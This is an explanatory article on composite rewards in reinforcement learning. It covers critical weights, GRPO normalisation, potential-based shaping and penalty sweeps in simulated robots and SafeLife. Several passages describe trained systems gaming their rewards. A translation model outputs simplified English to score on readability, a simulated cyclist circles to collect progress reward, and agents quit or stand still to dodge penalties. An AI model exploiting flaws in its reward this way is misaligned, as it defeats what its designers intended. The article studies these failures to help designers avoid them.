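# How auxiliary terms come to dominate or be neglected in composite rewards

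## What is a composite reward, and what does it mean for one term to dominate?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, software scores the result with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use this method to teach robots to walk and to train large language models to solve mathematics problems, write code and follow instructions.

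One score rarely covers everything a designer wants. A robot should move fast without wasting energy. A language model should answer correctly, but also briefly, and in a form that other software can read. Designers therefore tend to score these things separately and add up the scores. The result is a composite reward: a main objective, which measures what the designer chiefly wants, plus one or more auxiliary terms, each multiplied by a fixed number called its weight. With a single auxiliary term,

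$$R = R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{aux}}$$

In practice, an auxiliary term can dominate what the system learns even when its weight $w$ is small, or have no visible effect even when $w$ is sizable.

### Policies, returns and two examples

A policy is the rule that picks an action in a given situation, nowadays usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The aim of training, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. That sum, counted from a given moment onwards, is the return. Each reward in it shrinks by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

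$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84, so reaching the goal sooner gives a slightly higher return. Because the return is a sum, the return of a composite reward is the main objective's return plus $w$ times the auxiliary term's. The weight therefore multiplies a total that builds up over a whole episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. A bonus of 0.01 per step adds up to 10 over a thousand undiscounted steps, ten times a single reward of 1 for finishing the task.

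The simulated robot HalfCheetah has a very simple composite reward. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page defines the reward at each step as forward speed minus a control cost. The control cost, a rough stand-in for energy use, is 0.1 times the sum of the squared commands to the robot's six joints. Each command lies between −1 and 1, so the control cost never exceeds 0.6 per step, while the speed term is 5 when the robot runs at 5 metres per second. Standing still earns zero. A variant, the Farama Foundation's *mo-halfcheetah*, returns speed and control cost separately, and weights of 1.0 and 0.1 combine them into the original reward.

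A language model usually receives one reward for each complete response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's report on a family of reasoning models, describes a reward with two equally weighted terms. One checks the final answer, and the other checks that the model has put its reasoning between designated tags. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a five-term reward for a tool-using agent, with correctness at weight 1.00, a bonus for grounding answers in retrieved material, and penalties for cost, redundancy and number of actions. The bonus and penalties apply whether or not the answer is correct, so the agent can give up some correctness and make up the lost reward through the other terms.

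### How a reward changes the policy

Most of the methods that matter here are policy-gradient methods. The training software lets the current policy act, works out for each action which change to the parameters would make that action more probable, and then scales the change by how well the action turned out:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \text{average of } \; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

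Here $J$ is the expected return, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $A$ is the advantage, or how much better the action scored than some baseline. In the basic algorithm from *Lecture 6* of a Stanford course (Brunskill, 2026), the advantage is the return minus a baseline, which the software keeps refitting to the returns it observes. The policy therefore learns only from differences between the returns and the baseline. In an example from a walkinglabs tutorial, the average return in some situation is 8. An action that returns 10 has an advantage of +2 and becomes more likely, while an action that returns 6 has an advantage of −2 and becomes less likely, even though 6 is a positive score.

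Language-model training often uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which takes its baseline from other answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of $G$ responses (16 in DeepSeek-R1's case), and the software normalises their rewards within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning models, points out that this removes the need for a separate network to estimate returns. Take four responses to one mathematics problem, with 1 point for a correct answer and a format point at weight 0.5:

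| Response | Correct | Format | Composite reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.75 | +1.16 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.25 | +0.39 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −0.75 | −1.16 |

The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation, dividing by $G-1$, is 0.65. Training pushes the model strongly towards A, slightly towards B, and away from C and D. If the format point had carried weight 1, B and C would both have scored exactly the group mean, so neither would have moved the policy, even though B is right and C is wrong. A model can still improve with equal weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained on the equally weighted sum, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

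The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation. When nearly all responses to a prompt agree, the standard deviation is small, so the few that differ receive large advantages.

Training often uses two other quantities alongside the reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, often an earlier version of the same model. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible outputs, and is zero when one output is certain. Standard GRPO subtracts a small multiple of the KL divergence from the training objective instead of including it in the reward. DeepSeek-AI used a coefficient of 0.001.

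Finally, reward hacking means scoring highly by exploiting flaws in the reward without doing what its designer intended.

### Dominating and neglected

An auxiliary term dominates when the trained policy scores well on it by doing worse on the main objective than the designer intended. A term is neglected when the trained policy behaves about as it would have if trained without the term. Both definitions concern behaviour, and the natural test for both is a second training run that is identical except without the term.

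Measuring a reward term's effect requires comparing training runs with and without it, because comparing the model before and after training can mislead. DeepSeek-AI compared such runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, using an auxiliary reward for keeping the model's reasoning in one language. With the reward, language consistency stayed stable throughout training, so a before-and-after comparison would have suggested that the term did nothing. Without it, consistency steadily deteriorated, so the term was far from neglected. The term also slightly lowered performance on a coding benchmark and left mathematics performance about the same. The developers accepted the loss because readers prefer reasoning in one language. By the definition above, the term did not dominate, though the same loss would count as domination for a designer who cared only about code.

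*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of one term dominating. The researchers trained models to translate English into Japanese with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for how easy the Japanese is to read. Under ordinary GRPO, a small Llama model's average readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In the example they print, the model returned a simplified English paraphrase instead of Japanese, and the readability formula scored it 0.99. A language-model judge preferred the trained model's output to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. These comparisons are with the untrained model, not with one trained on accuracy alone, but the failure to translate was clearly unintended.

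In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of neglect. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for correct format. Ordinary GRPO brought format compliance to 76%. A variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation raised tool-calling accuracy from 18% to 29%, but its format compliance averaged 0% over five runs, below the untrained model's 5%. They did no run without the format reward, but such a run could not have scored below 0%, so the format reward did not improve compliance under this variant.

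### Why the written weight is a poor guide

A weight means little without the size of the quantity it multiplies. In the Farama Foundation's documentation for *Ant*, a four-legged robot, the default weight is 0.5 for the control cost and 0.0005 for the contact-force penalty, a thousand times smaller. But the control cost sums eight squared commands and the contact penalty sums 78 squared forces, with commands and forces clipped to the same range. At their largest, the two terms are 4 and about 0.04 per step, so the gap is closer to a hundredfold. The sensible weight also depends on the robot. For the same task, the examples in the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* announcement use a control weight of 0.001 for one commercial four-legged robot and 0.05 for another. The choice of units can also make a weight misleading. A sample configuration in the *Rewards* documentation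 for mjlab, a robotics framework, uses a weight of 1.0 for staying alive and −0.0001 for squared joint torque. If twelve joints each exerted 20 newton-metres, the torque penalty would be 0.48, about half the reward for staying alive.

Group normalisation can also cancel a term's weight when that term is the only one that varies within the group. Suppose the mathematics problem above is too hard and all four responses are wrong, but two have the right format. The composite rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +0.87 for the two correctly formatted responses and −0.87 for the others. If the format weight is cut to 0.01, the rewards and their standard deviation both shrink fiftyfold, so the advantages stay the same (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that some software adds to avoid dividing by zero). On that prompt, the model learns only format, and just as strongly as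 before.

Conversely, a term has no influence when every response in a group scores the same on it. If every response earns the format point, subtracting the mean removes it, whatever its weight. *JudgePanel* (2026) designs a scheme for adjusting weights during training around this problem. The same thing happens to a term that every response fails, as *CompoWorld* (2026) notes in its analysis of rewards made from checklists. This second case is more worrying because the designer will probably raise the weight on the failing requirement, which does nothing until some response meets it.

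Raising a reward's weight can even lower its score. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared different weightings of three rewards, for the syntax, clarity and meaning of machine-written workflow models. Raising syntax from an equal third of the total weight to 60% lowered the syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662. The policy had collapsed into a narrow set of mostly rule-breaking outputs, so this result is little guide to how weights behave in a healthy run, but it does show that a designer cannot predict the outcome from the formula alone. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, call reward weights "an unreliable interface for controlling trade-offs". They are arguing for a rival method that trains a separate policy for each reward, but the arithmetic above supports their claim.

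### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When someone reports that an auxiliary term "took over", they may mean any of three things.

The best policy under the summed reward depends on the task and the reward, not on the learning algorithm. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. If the bonus is large enough, that is the highest-scoring policy, and a better training algorithm will only find it sooner. As a term's weight changes, the best policy can switch abruptly from one behaviour to another at a value called a critical weight. Murphy cites a proof that a bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any function that scores states, because it changes the total reward only by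 a constant.

Which term drives the updates depends on the responses the current policy produces, so it can change from one week of training to the next, or from one prompt to another. Ichihara and colleagues show that under GRPO, the advantage most closely follows the reward that varies most within the group. That reward need not be the one with the largest weight, or the one the designer cares about.

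In another experiment, on mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues gave equal weight to a correct answer and to staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The model reached the full score for length within roughly the first 100 of 500 training steps, while correctness dipped. Under their own method, which normalises each reward separately, correctness then recovered and kept rising, but under ordinary GRPO it began to fall again after about step 400. The length reward's early lead therefore could not have shown which outcome would follow.

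These questions can have opposite answers, and the right fix depends on which question applies. The soccer agent needs a smaller or redesigned bonus, because the reward favours the policy it learned. The tool-calling model had 0% format compliance because of how training turned its rewards into updates. The best policy under those rewards was the intended one, since a correct call in the correct format earns both and neither reward interferes with the other.

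## How does the best policy change as a weight changes?

This section assumes that training always finds the best policy for the given reward. Real training often doesn't, as in the case of the tool-calling model with 0% format compliance, but the assumption isolates the effect of the weight.

### Four policies and two critical weights

Suppose a robot has only four possible policies. These policies, with their task return and energy use over one episode, are idle (0, 0), walk (60, 20), jog (70, 50) and sprint (100, 80). The designer's composite reward is the task return minus $w$ times the energy use.

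A policy's two totals do not depend on the weight, so its score is a straight line in $w$. The line starts at the task return and falls with a slope equal to the cost:

$$\text{idle: } 0 \qquad \text{walk: } 60-20w \qquad \text{jog: } 70-50w \qquad \text{sprint: } 100-80w$$

At any weight, the best policy is the one whose line is highest. The sprint line starts highest but falls fastest. It crosses the walk line where $100-80w = 60-20w$, at $w = 2/3$, and the walk line crosses the idle line where $60-20w = 0$, at $w = 3$. These are the two critical weights. Sprint is best below 2/3, walk between 2/3 and 3, and idle above 3.

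| Weight | Idle | Walk | Jog | Sprint | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 | 100 | sprint |
| 0.6 | 0 | 48 | 40 | 52 | sprint |
| 0.7 | 0 | 46 | 35 | 44 | walk |
| 2.9 | 0 | 2 | −75 | −132 | walk |
| 3.1 | 0 | −2 | −85 | −148 | idle |

Raising the weight from 0.6 to 0.7 cuts the task return from 100 to 60 and the cost from 80 to 20. The robot then walks the same way at weights of 0.7, 1, 2 and 2.9, but stops moving at 3.1. A designer who tried only those four weights might reasonably conclude that the penalty hardly matters.

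Both switches are hard to detect from the composite score because it does not jump. At $w = 2/3$ walk and sprint both score 46.7, and the best score falls only from 52 to 46 as the weight goes from 0.6 to 0.7. The designer has to plot the task return and the cost separately to see the change.

A critical weight is an exchange rate between task return and cost. Switching from sprint to walk gives up 40 units of task return and saves 60 units of cost, so it is worth doing once a unit of cost counts for more than 40/60 of a unit of task return. Like any weight, this rate depends on the units of measurement. For this reason, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) warn in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that a reward on a much larger scale than the others can dominate even at a small weight.

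### The general result

The same argument works for any task, since every policy's expected composite return is a straight line when plotted against $w$. The best achievable return at each weight is the height of the highest line there. These heights form the upper envelope, a curve made of straight pieces that meet at corners. The same policy stays best along each piece, and the best policy changes at each corner.

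*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives this account for any number of objectives. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) proves that the optimal value is convex and piecewise linear in the weights. Researchers call critical weights "corner weights". A convex coverage set is a set of policies that includes a best one for every possible weighting. For the robot, that set is idle, walk and sprint.

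The number of critical weights is finite if the task has finitely many states and actions. At a fixed weight, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state does at least as well as any policy that randomises. There are only $|A|^{|S|}$ such policies for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. The convergence proof in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) relies on this fact. Many tasks need far fewer policies to cover every weight. In mountain car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a fuel cost to the usual time penalty and found that the convex coverage set had two members, so the task has a single critical weight.

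Crossing a critical weight can change the best policy very little. Li and colleagues proved that, in a finite problem, neighbouring corners of the set of achievable returns almost always belong to policies that differ in just one state. But a change in one state can still determine the whole episode, as when a robot at the starting line chooses between stepping forward and staying put.

With continuous actions, the best policy can also change gradually. Suppose a robot can pick any speed $v$ from 0 to 1 and receives a reward of $v - w v^2$. Its best speed is $1/(2w)$ once $w$ exceeds 0.5, so it slows down smoothly as the weight rises. But if any movement also incurs a fixed energy penalty of 0.25, the best speed falls smoothly to 0.5 at $w=1$ and then drops straight to 0. A real robot's response to a rising penalty may well include both gradual and abrupt changes.

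If one policy is best on both terms, as in the tool-calling task, it stays best at every positive weight, so there is no critical weight.

The straight lines also imply that raising a term's weight never lowers that term's return under the best policy. Let the best policy at weight $w$ earn main return $M$ and auxiliary return $A$, and let the best policy at a higher weight $w'$ earn $M'$ and $A'$. Each is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

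$$M + wA \ge M' + wA' \qquad\text{and}\qquad M' + w'A' \ge M + w'A$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling leaves $(w'-w)(A'-A) \ge 0$, so $A'$ is at least as large as $A$. In the workflow-model experiment, the syntax score was much lower when the syntax weight was higher. If the other two weights stayed in the same ratio, training must have failed to find the best policy for at least one of the weightings.

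### Finding the critical weights

The straight lines let a designer find critical weights more quickly than by training at many evenly spaced values. Mossalam and colleagues build on optimistic linear support, a method that trains at the weights where known lines cross.

1. Train on task return alone, which gives sprint, and on cost alone, which gives idle.
2. Their lines cross at $w = 1.25$, so train there. Walk scores 35, while sprint and idle both score 0.
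3. Walk's line crosses sprint's at 2/3 and idle's at 3, so train at both. Neither run finds anything better, and the search is over.

Five runs map the entire range of weights, but only if each run finds the true best policy. Mossalam and colleagues had no guarantee of this because they used deep neural networks, so they could only estimate how much improvement remained at each crossing. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) applies the same kind of search to power-grid control.

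### Compromises that no weight selects

Jog never appears in the table's last column, and a finer search over $w$ would not change that. It beats walk only when $w < 1/3$ and sprint only when $w > 1$, so it never beats both at once. It comes closest at $w = 2/3$, where it trails both by 10.

No weight selects jog, even though it has a higher task return than walk and a lower cost than sprint, and none of the other three policies beats it on both. This is because jog falls below the straight line between walk and sprint on a plot of task return against cost. At jog's cost of 50, that line gives a task return of 80, which a robot could average by sprinting in half its episodes and walking in the other half. Jog would need a task return above 80 for any weight to select it, and even at 81 it would be best only for weights between about 0.63 and 0.70.

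Roijers and colleagues give a similar example about mining. One site yields only the first mineral, another only the second, and a third yields both but less in total. The owner may prefer the third site, perhaps to keep two sets of clients happy, but there may be no prices for the two minerals at which it is the most valuable. The same problem arises in deep sea treasure, a test problem in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. Mossalam and colleagues had to change the treasures' values so that every treasure would be the best choice at some weight.

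Sometimes no fixed weighting produces the desired behaviour. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a hub between them. It can stay in a region but not at the hub. The agent meets the requirement exactly if it always chooses at random between its two available moves. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 per step at the hub and some weight per step in each region.

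- If the regions' weights differ, the best policy ignores the region with the lower one.
- If both are above 1, it settles in one region and never returns to the hub.
- If both are below 1, it returns to the hub every second step, which leaves too little time for the regions.
- If both equal 1, every policy scores the same, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the right one.

A designer who wants an outcome like this has to change the form of the objective, for example by imposing a constraint.

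### How per-step terms add up

The robot example used totals for a whole episode, but designers usually write rewards per step, so the length of the episode matters too. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for finishing a task that takes 1,000 steps, and a penalty of 0.01 per step. Finishing scores $1 - 10 = -9$. If the robot can end the episode on the first step, say by falling over, it scores −0.01, so the best policy is to fall over at once.

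In general, finishing a task in $N$ steps beats quitting immediately only if the penalty is below roughly $1/N$, or 0.001 here. The same penalty of 0.01 would do no harm in a task that takes 50 steps. A weight tuned on a short version of a task can therefore fail on a longer one.

Discounting makes this worse when the main reward comes at the end. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 after 1,000 steps is worth about 0.00004 at the start, while the penalties still add up to about 1. The critical penalty drops from 0.001 to about 0.0000004. The problem mostly disappears if both terms arrive at every step, as speed and control cost do in HalfCheetah, because a longer episode then increases both totals.

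Bonuses also accumulate, and they can keep the agent from ever finishing. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of an agent that must ride a bicycle to a distant goal and also earns a reward for balancing. The balancing rewards may add up to more than the reward for arriving. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles.

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, built a small grid world with this flaw. The agent earns 100 for reaching the goal and 50 for entering the central square, which the designer might have meant to encourage progress. If the agent can re-enter that square every second step, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and no time limit, the bonus is worth $50/(1-0.99^2)$, or about 2,500. The designer would have to cut the bonus to about 2 to make heading for the goal the better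 policy.

### An auxiliary term that never changes the best policy

The circling bicycle has happened in simulation. Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist in 1998 for progress towards a goal, and it learned to circle and collect the progress reward repeatedly. Adding rewards to guide learning is known as reward shaping.

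Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that the form of bonus described earlier avoids the problem. The function $\Phi$ that scores states is called a potential, and the agent earns the discounted change in it:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over three steps, the discounted sum of these payments is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

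Every potential in between appears twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. Over $T$ steps, the total is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. In a task that never ends, the first term goes to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer sets $\Phi$ to zero in every final state. Either way, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on where the episode starts.

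All policies therefore earn the same auxiliary return, so their lines have the same slope and never cross. This means there are no critical weights, and the best policy is the same whether $w$ is 0.01 or 1,000.

Suppose a cyclist starts 100 metres from the goal, the potential is minus the distance in metres, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Standing still then earns a shaping reward of $0.99 \times (-100) + 100 = 1$ at every step, forever, for a discounted total of 100. Riding to the goal also earns a discounted total of 100 in shaping reward, so the two differ only in the reward for arriving. Bahrpeyma corrects a common misstatement on this point by explaining that individual steps in a loop can earn shaping reward, but a policy cannot raise its total by looping.

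Without the zero in final states, episodes that end in different places collect different totals, so the lines have different slopes again and critical weights can reappear. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment, unless the designer knows something more about the task.

### What potential-based shaping cannot do

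This guarantee also means that a potential-based term cannot be used to favour one outcome over another. An energy penalty is supposed to make the robot move in a way that uses less energy, but if the designer rewrote it as a potential, it would not change the best policy at any weight. Potential-based shaping can therefore speed up learning, but it does not help a designer who wants energy, length or style to affect the final behaviour.

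Some algorithms learn Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking a given action in a given state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that for these algorithms, potential-based shaping has only the same effect as adding the potential $\Phi$ to the initial estimates and leaving the reward unchanged. Shaping therefore helps when $\Phi$ provides good initial estimates, but a poor choice can slow learning badly, because an agent whose initial estimates are too low may take exponentially long to find the goal.

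For policy-gradient methods, Gupta and colleagues proved that shaping leaves the expected update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. Because of the same cancellation, shaping adds $-\Phi(s_t)$ to the return from any step onwards, whichever action the agent takes next, so on average it doesn't push the policy towards any action. It acts as a baseline, and most training software already subtracts one.

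The theory also leaves out much of what happens inside a neural network. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential in every non-final state measurably improved learning, although it should make no difference because it shifts all policies' returns equally. If the potential changes during training and the software reuses stored experience, updating $\Phi(s')$ in an old record but not $\Phi(s)$ stops the terms from cancelling.

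Designers often want to reward particular actions, but an ordinary potential cannot do this because it scores only states. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method that converts any reward into a potential that also depends on the action, and reports that the conversion was later shown to be able to change the best policy. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that this happens because shaping with such a potential shifts the Q-values of different actions by different amounts, so the agent must add $\Phi(s,a)$ back before comparing them.

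### Letting the main objective choose the blend

Gupta and colleagues propose that software should learn how to combine the rewards. Their method, BARFI, has two levels. At the inner level, an ordinary algorithm trains a policy on a blended reward:

$$r(s,a) = \phi_1(s,a) + \phi_2(s)\,r_{\text{main}}(s,a) + \phi_3(s)\,r_{\text{aux}}(s,a)$$

The outer level measures how well that policy does on the main objective alone and adjusts the three $\phi$ functions to improve the result. If the auxiliary reward misleads the agent, the outer level can set $\phi_3$ to zero. An extra term favours blends that work even with a small discount factor, because they give the agent useful feedback sooner.

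It is hard to work out how the trained policy would change if the blend changed slightly. When inner training has converged, the average policy update is zero, and it must be zero again after the policy has adapted to a new blend. That condition determines how the policy's parameters change. Solving for this change exactly would require inverting a very large matrix of second derivatives, so BARFI uses an approximation.

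The researchers tested three ways of combining rewards on mountain car and on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Some auxiliary rewards encouraged copying a known good policy, one encouraged copying a bad policy, and one encouraged high speed, which is only loosely related to success in mountain car. Scores measure only the main objective, and higher is better.

| Combination | CartPole, good policy | CartPole, bad policy | Mountain car, good policy | Mountain car, high speed |
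|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential form | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The plain sum did very well with good advice and collapsed with bad advice. The potential form did the reverse on CartPole. The rewards for copying a policy depend on the action, so the guarantee did not apply, and the formula turned good advice into a penalty. For example, if the agent earns an advice reward of 1 at two successive steps, the shaping term is $\gamma \times 1 - 1$, which is negative. These results show the risk of using the formula outside its conditions, but they are not evidence against the theorem. The high-speed result on mountain car may be more informative, because speed is part of the car's state. If the guarantee did hold there, the best policy was unchanged and training failed to find it.

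BARFI's score was at or near the best in every column. In the grid world with the tempting central square, it learned to penalise entering the square. On HalfCheetah, all the methods appeared to learn with the usual control cost, but when the researchers multiplied that cost by four, only BARFI and a variant of it made progress.

BARFI assumes that the auxiliary reward is meant to help achieve the main objective, but often the designer wants what it rewards for its own sake. For the four-policy robot, the outer level would choose sprint because it optimizes only task return, however much the designer cared about energy. A designer who wants the robot to walk still has to specify, in some form, how much energy use is acceptable.

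## How sensitive is learned behaviour to the weight in simulated control tasks?

A modest change in a penalty's weight can make the difference between a robot that ignores the penalty and one that never does its task. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which introduces an algorithm that keeps a cost below a set limit. They compared it with ordinary training on the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost.

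In the Ant-Circle task, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle, but the safe region is narrower than the circle and has no walls. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside the region, plus an estimate of how likely it is to leave soon. Robots trained with a penalty coefficient of 1 maximised their reward but incurred very high costs, while those trained with a coefficient of 5 kept the cost low but never learned to earn any reward.

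The constrained algorithm found a compromise on this task, so one existed. The fixed-penalty runs can't show why training with a coefficient of 5 didn't find it. The best policy may switch to inactivity at a critical weight between 1 and 5, or training may have failed to find a better policy.

### One penalty, five robots

Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, tested a much wider range of penalty coefficients on five simulated robots, including Ant and HalfCheetah. They tried eight values from 0.00001 to 100, each ten times the last. The penalty applied to the average torque per motor, which they wanted to keep below 0.4. Each run lasted a million steps.

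Coefficients up to 0.1 often gave high reward but too much torque, while coefficients of 1 or more usually gave less torque but poor movement. No value suited all five robots. The two smallest coefficients gave scores of about 4,000 on Ant and 7,500 on HalfCheetah, but Hu and colleagues single out 0.1 for the Swimmer robot, which is at least a thousand times larger than either.

Their training method evolves a population of policies alongside the main learner. In these runs it selected those policies on reward alone, so much of the learner's data came from policies that were not selected for avoiding the penalty. On HalfCheetah, large coefficients cut the torque quickly at first, but the torque rose again between 100,000 and 500,000 steps as the reward improved. The same penalties would probably have had a stronger effect on an ordinary learner. The sweep is therefore better evidence that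 the right weight differs between robots than of the weight at which any one robot's behaviour switches.

### Side effects in SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) studied a penalty for collateral damage. SafeLife is a grid world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for creating patterns on marked squares or removing unwanted patterns, then heads for an exit. It earns no points for other patterns, and the researchers measure how badly it disrupts them.

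During training, the agent receives a penalty for each cell it finds changed from the starting state, and the penalty is reversed if the cell returns to that state. The table shows results for pattern removal, with one agent per penalty, tested ten times on each of 100 levels. "Task" is the share of available points the agent earned, and "damage" is scored from 0, meaning none. Some levels start with nothing moving, and others contain sources of random new growth.

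| Penalty per cell | Task, still levels | Damage, still levels | Task, random growth | Damage, random growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 0.27 | 76% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.21 | 70% | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 70% | 0.19 | 29% | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 49% | 0.12 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 2.0 | 53% | 0.10 | no run | no run |

On still levels, the trade-off is fairly gradual, but the agent becomes hesitant: its average episode grows from 69 steps with no penalty to 562 at a penalty of 2, against a limit of about 1,000. With random growth, the same penalties destroy performance. New cells keep appearing whatever the agent does, so it is penalised for changes it didn't cause, and this noise obscures the task reward.

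The penalty also produced unwanted behaviour. At a weight of 0.5, disruption of the randomly growing patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91, because erasing new growth brings the board closer to its starting state.

Agents were even more sensitive to the penalty on navigation levels, where they only have to reach the exit. The share of completed levels fell from 64.0% with no penalty to 6.7% at 0.1 and 3.4% at 0.2, while damage rose from 0.62 to 0.65 and then 0.75. The penalty therefore impaired navigation without reducing damage. These agents were already weak navigators, since they had no memory and could get caught in loops around obstacles.

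*Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, published by Weights & Biases, a company that makes experiment-tracking software, reports a separate sweep in which behaviour changed abruptly on the pattern-removal task with random growth. The exact penalty hardly mattered below about 0.35, but above that performance dropped quickly. Damage fell to near zero only after performance had dropped, so no setting in between worked well. Wainwright and Eckersley's agent still completed 70% of the task at a penalty of 0.5, so the threshold seems to depend on the details of training as well as on the task.

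### How the discount factor changes the penalty

The discount factor $\gamma$ can shift the balance between reward and penalty without any change to the weight. In SafeLife, the agent loses the points for a pattern if the pattern later breaks. Suppose it creates a cell worth 3 points and the cell dies 20 steps later. The discounted gain is

$$3\,(1-\gamma^{20})$$

which is 1.37 at $\gamma = 0.97$ but only 0.55 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If creating the cell also does permanent damage to one neighbouring cell, the agent pays the full penalty at once. The penalty at which the whole manoeuvre stops being worthwhile therefore falls from 1.37 to 0.55.

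The patterns an inexperienced agent creates usually don't last, so a high discount factor gives it little reason to create any. With a low discount factor, an agent may get stuck protecting a pattern to avoid immediate losses. Wainwright and Eckersley chose a discount factor of 0.97 and found that performance was sensitive to this choice, especially early in training.

Weights & Biases varied the penalty and the discount factor together only in navigation, where the discount factor had a weak effect on the overall score and the penalty a much larger one. Navigation offers no points for creating patterns, so this result is weak evidence about the tasks where the calculation above applies.

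### Why a beginner learns to stand still

The last section assumed that training finds the best policy. In practice, a learner starts with near-random behaviour and usually incurs the penalty long before it finds the reward.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 100 for reaching a goal and, at a weight of 1, a penalty of 50 per episode for the effort of moving. A trained robot that always reaches the goal scores $100 - 50 = 50$, so moving is better than standing still, which scores 0. But an untrained robot that reaches the goal once in a thousand episodes averages $0.1 - 50 = -49.9$. The episodes in which it happened to move least score above its baseline, so training makes movement less likely. The robot then reaches the goal even less often, and may never do so often enough to learn that the reward outweighs the penalty.

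If the robot reaches the goal with probability $p$, moving beats standing still only when

$$w < \frac{100\,p}{50} = 2p$$

Attempting the task earns the expert more reward than giving up as long as the weight is below 2, but for the beginner the weight must be below 0.002. At weights in between, the beginner gets more reward by giving up, even though the task is worth doing once learned.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem for cars. With a heavy collision penalty, an algorithm may correctly learn that driving with its current policy is too dangerous, and settle on not moving. They suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

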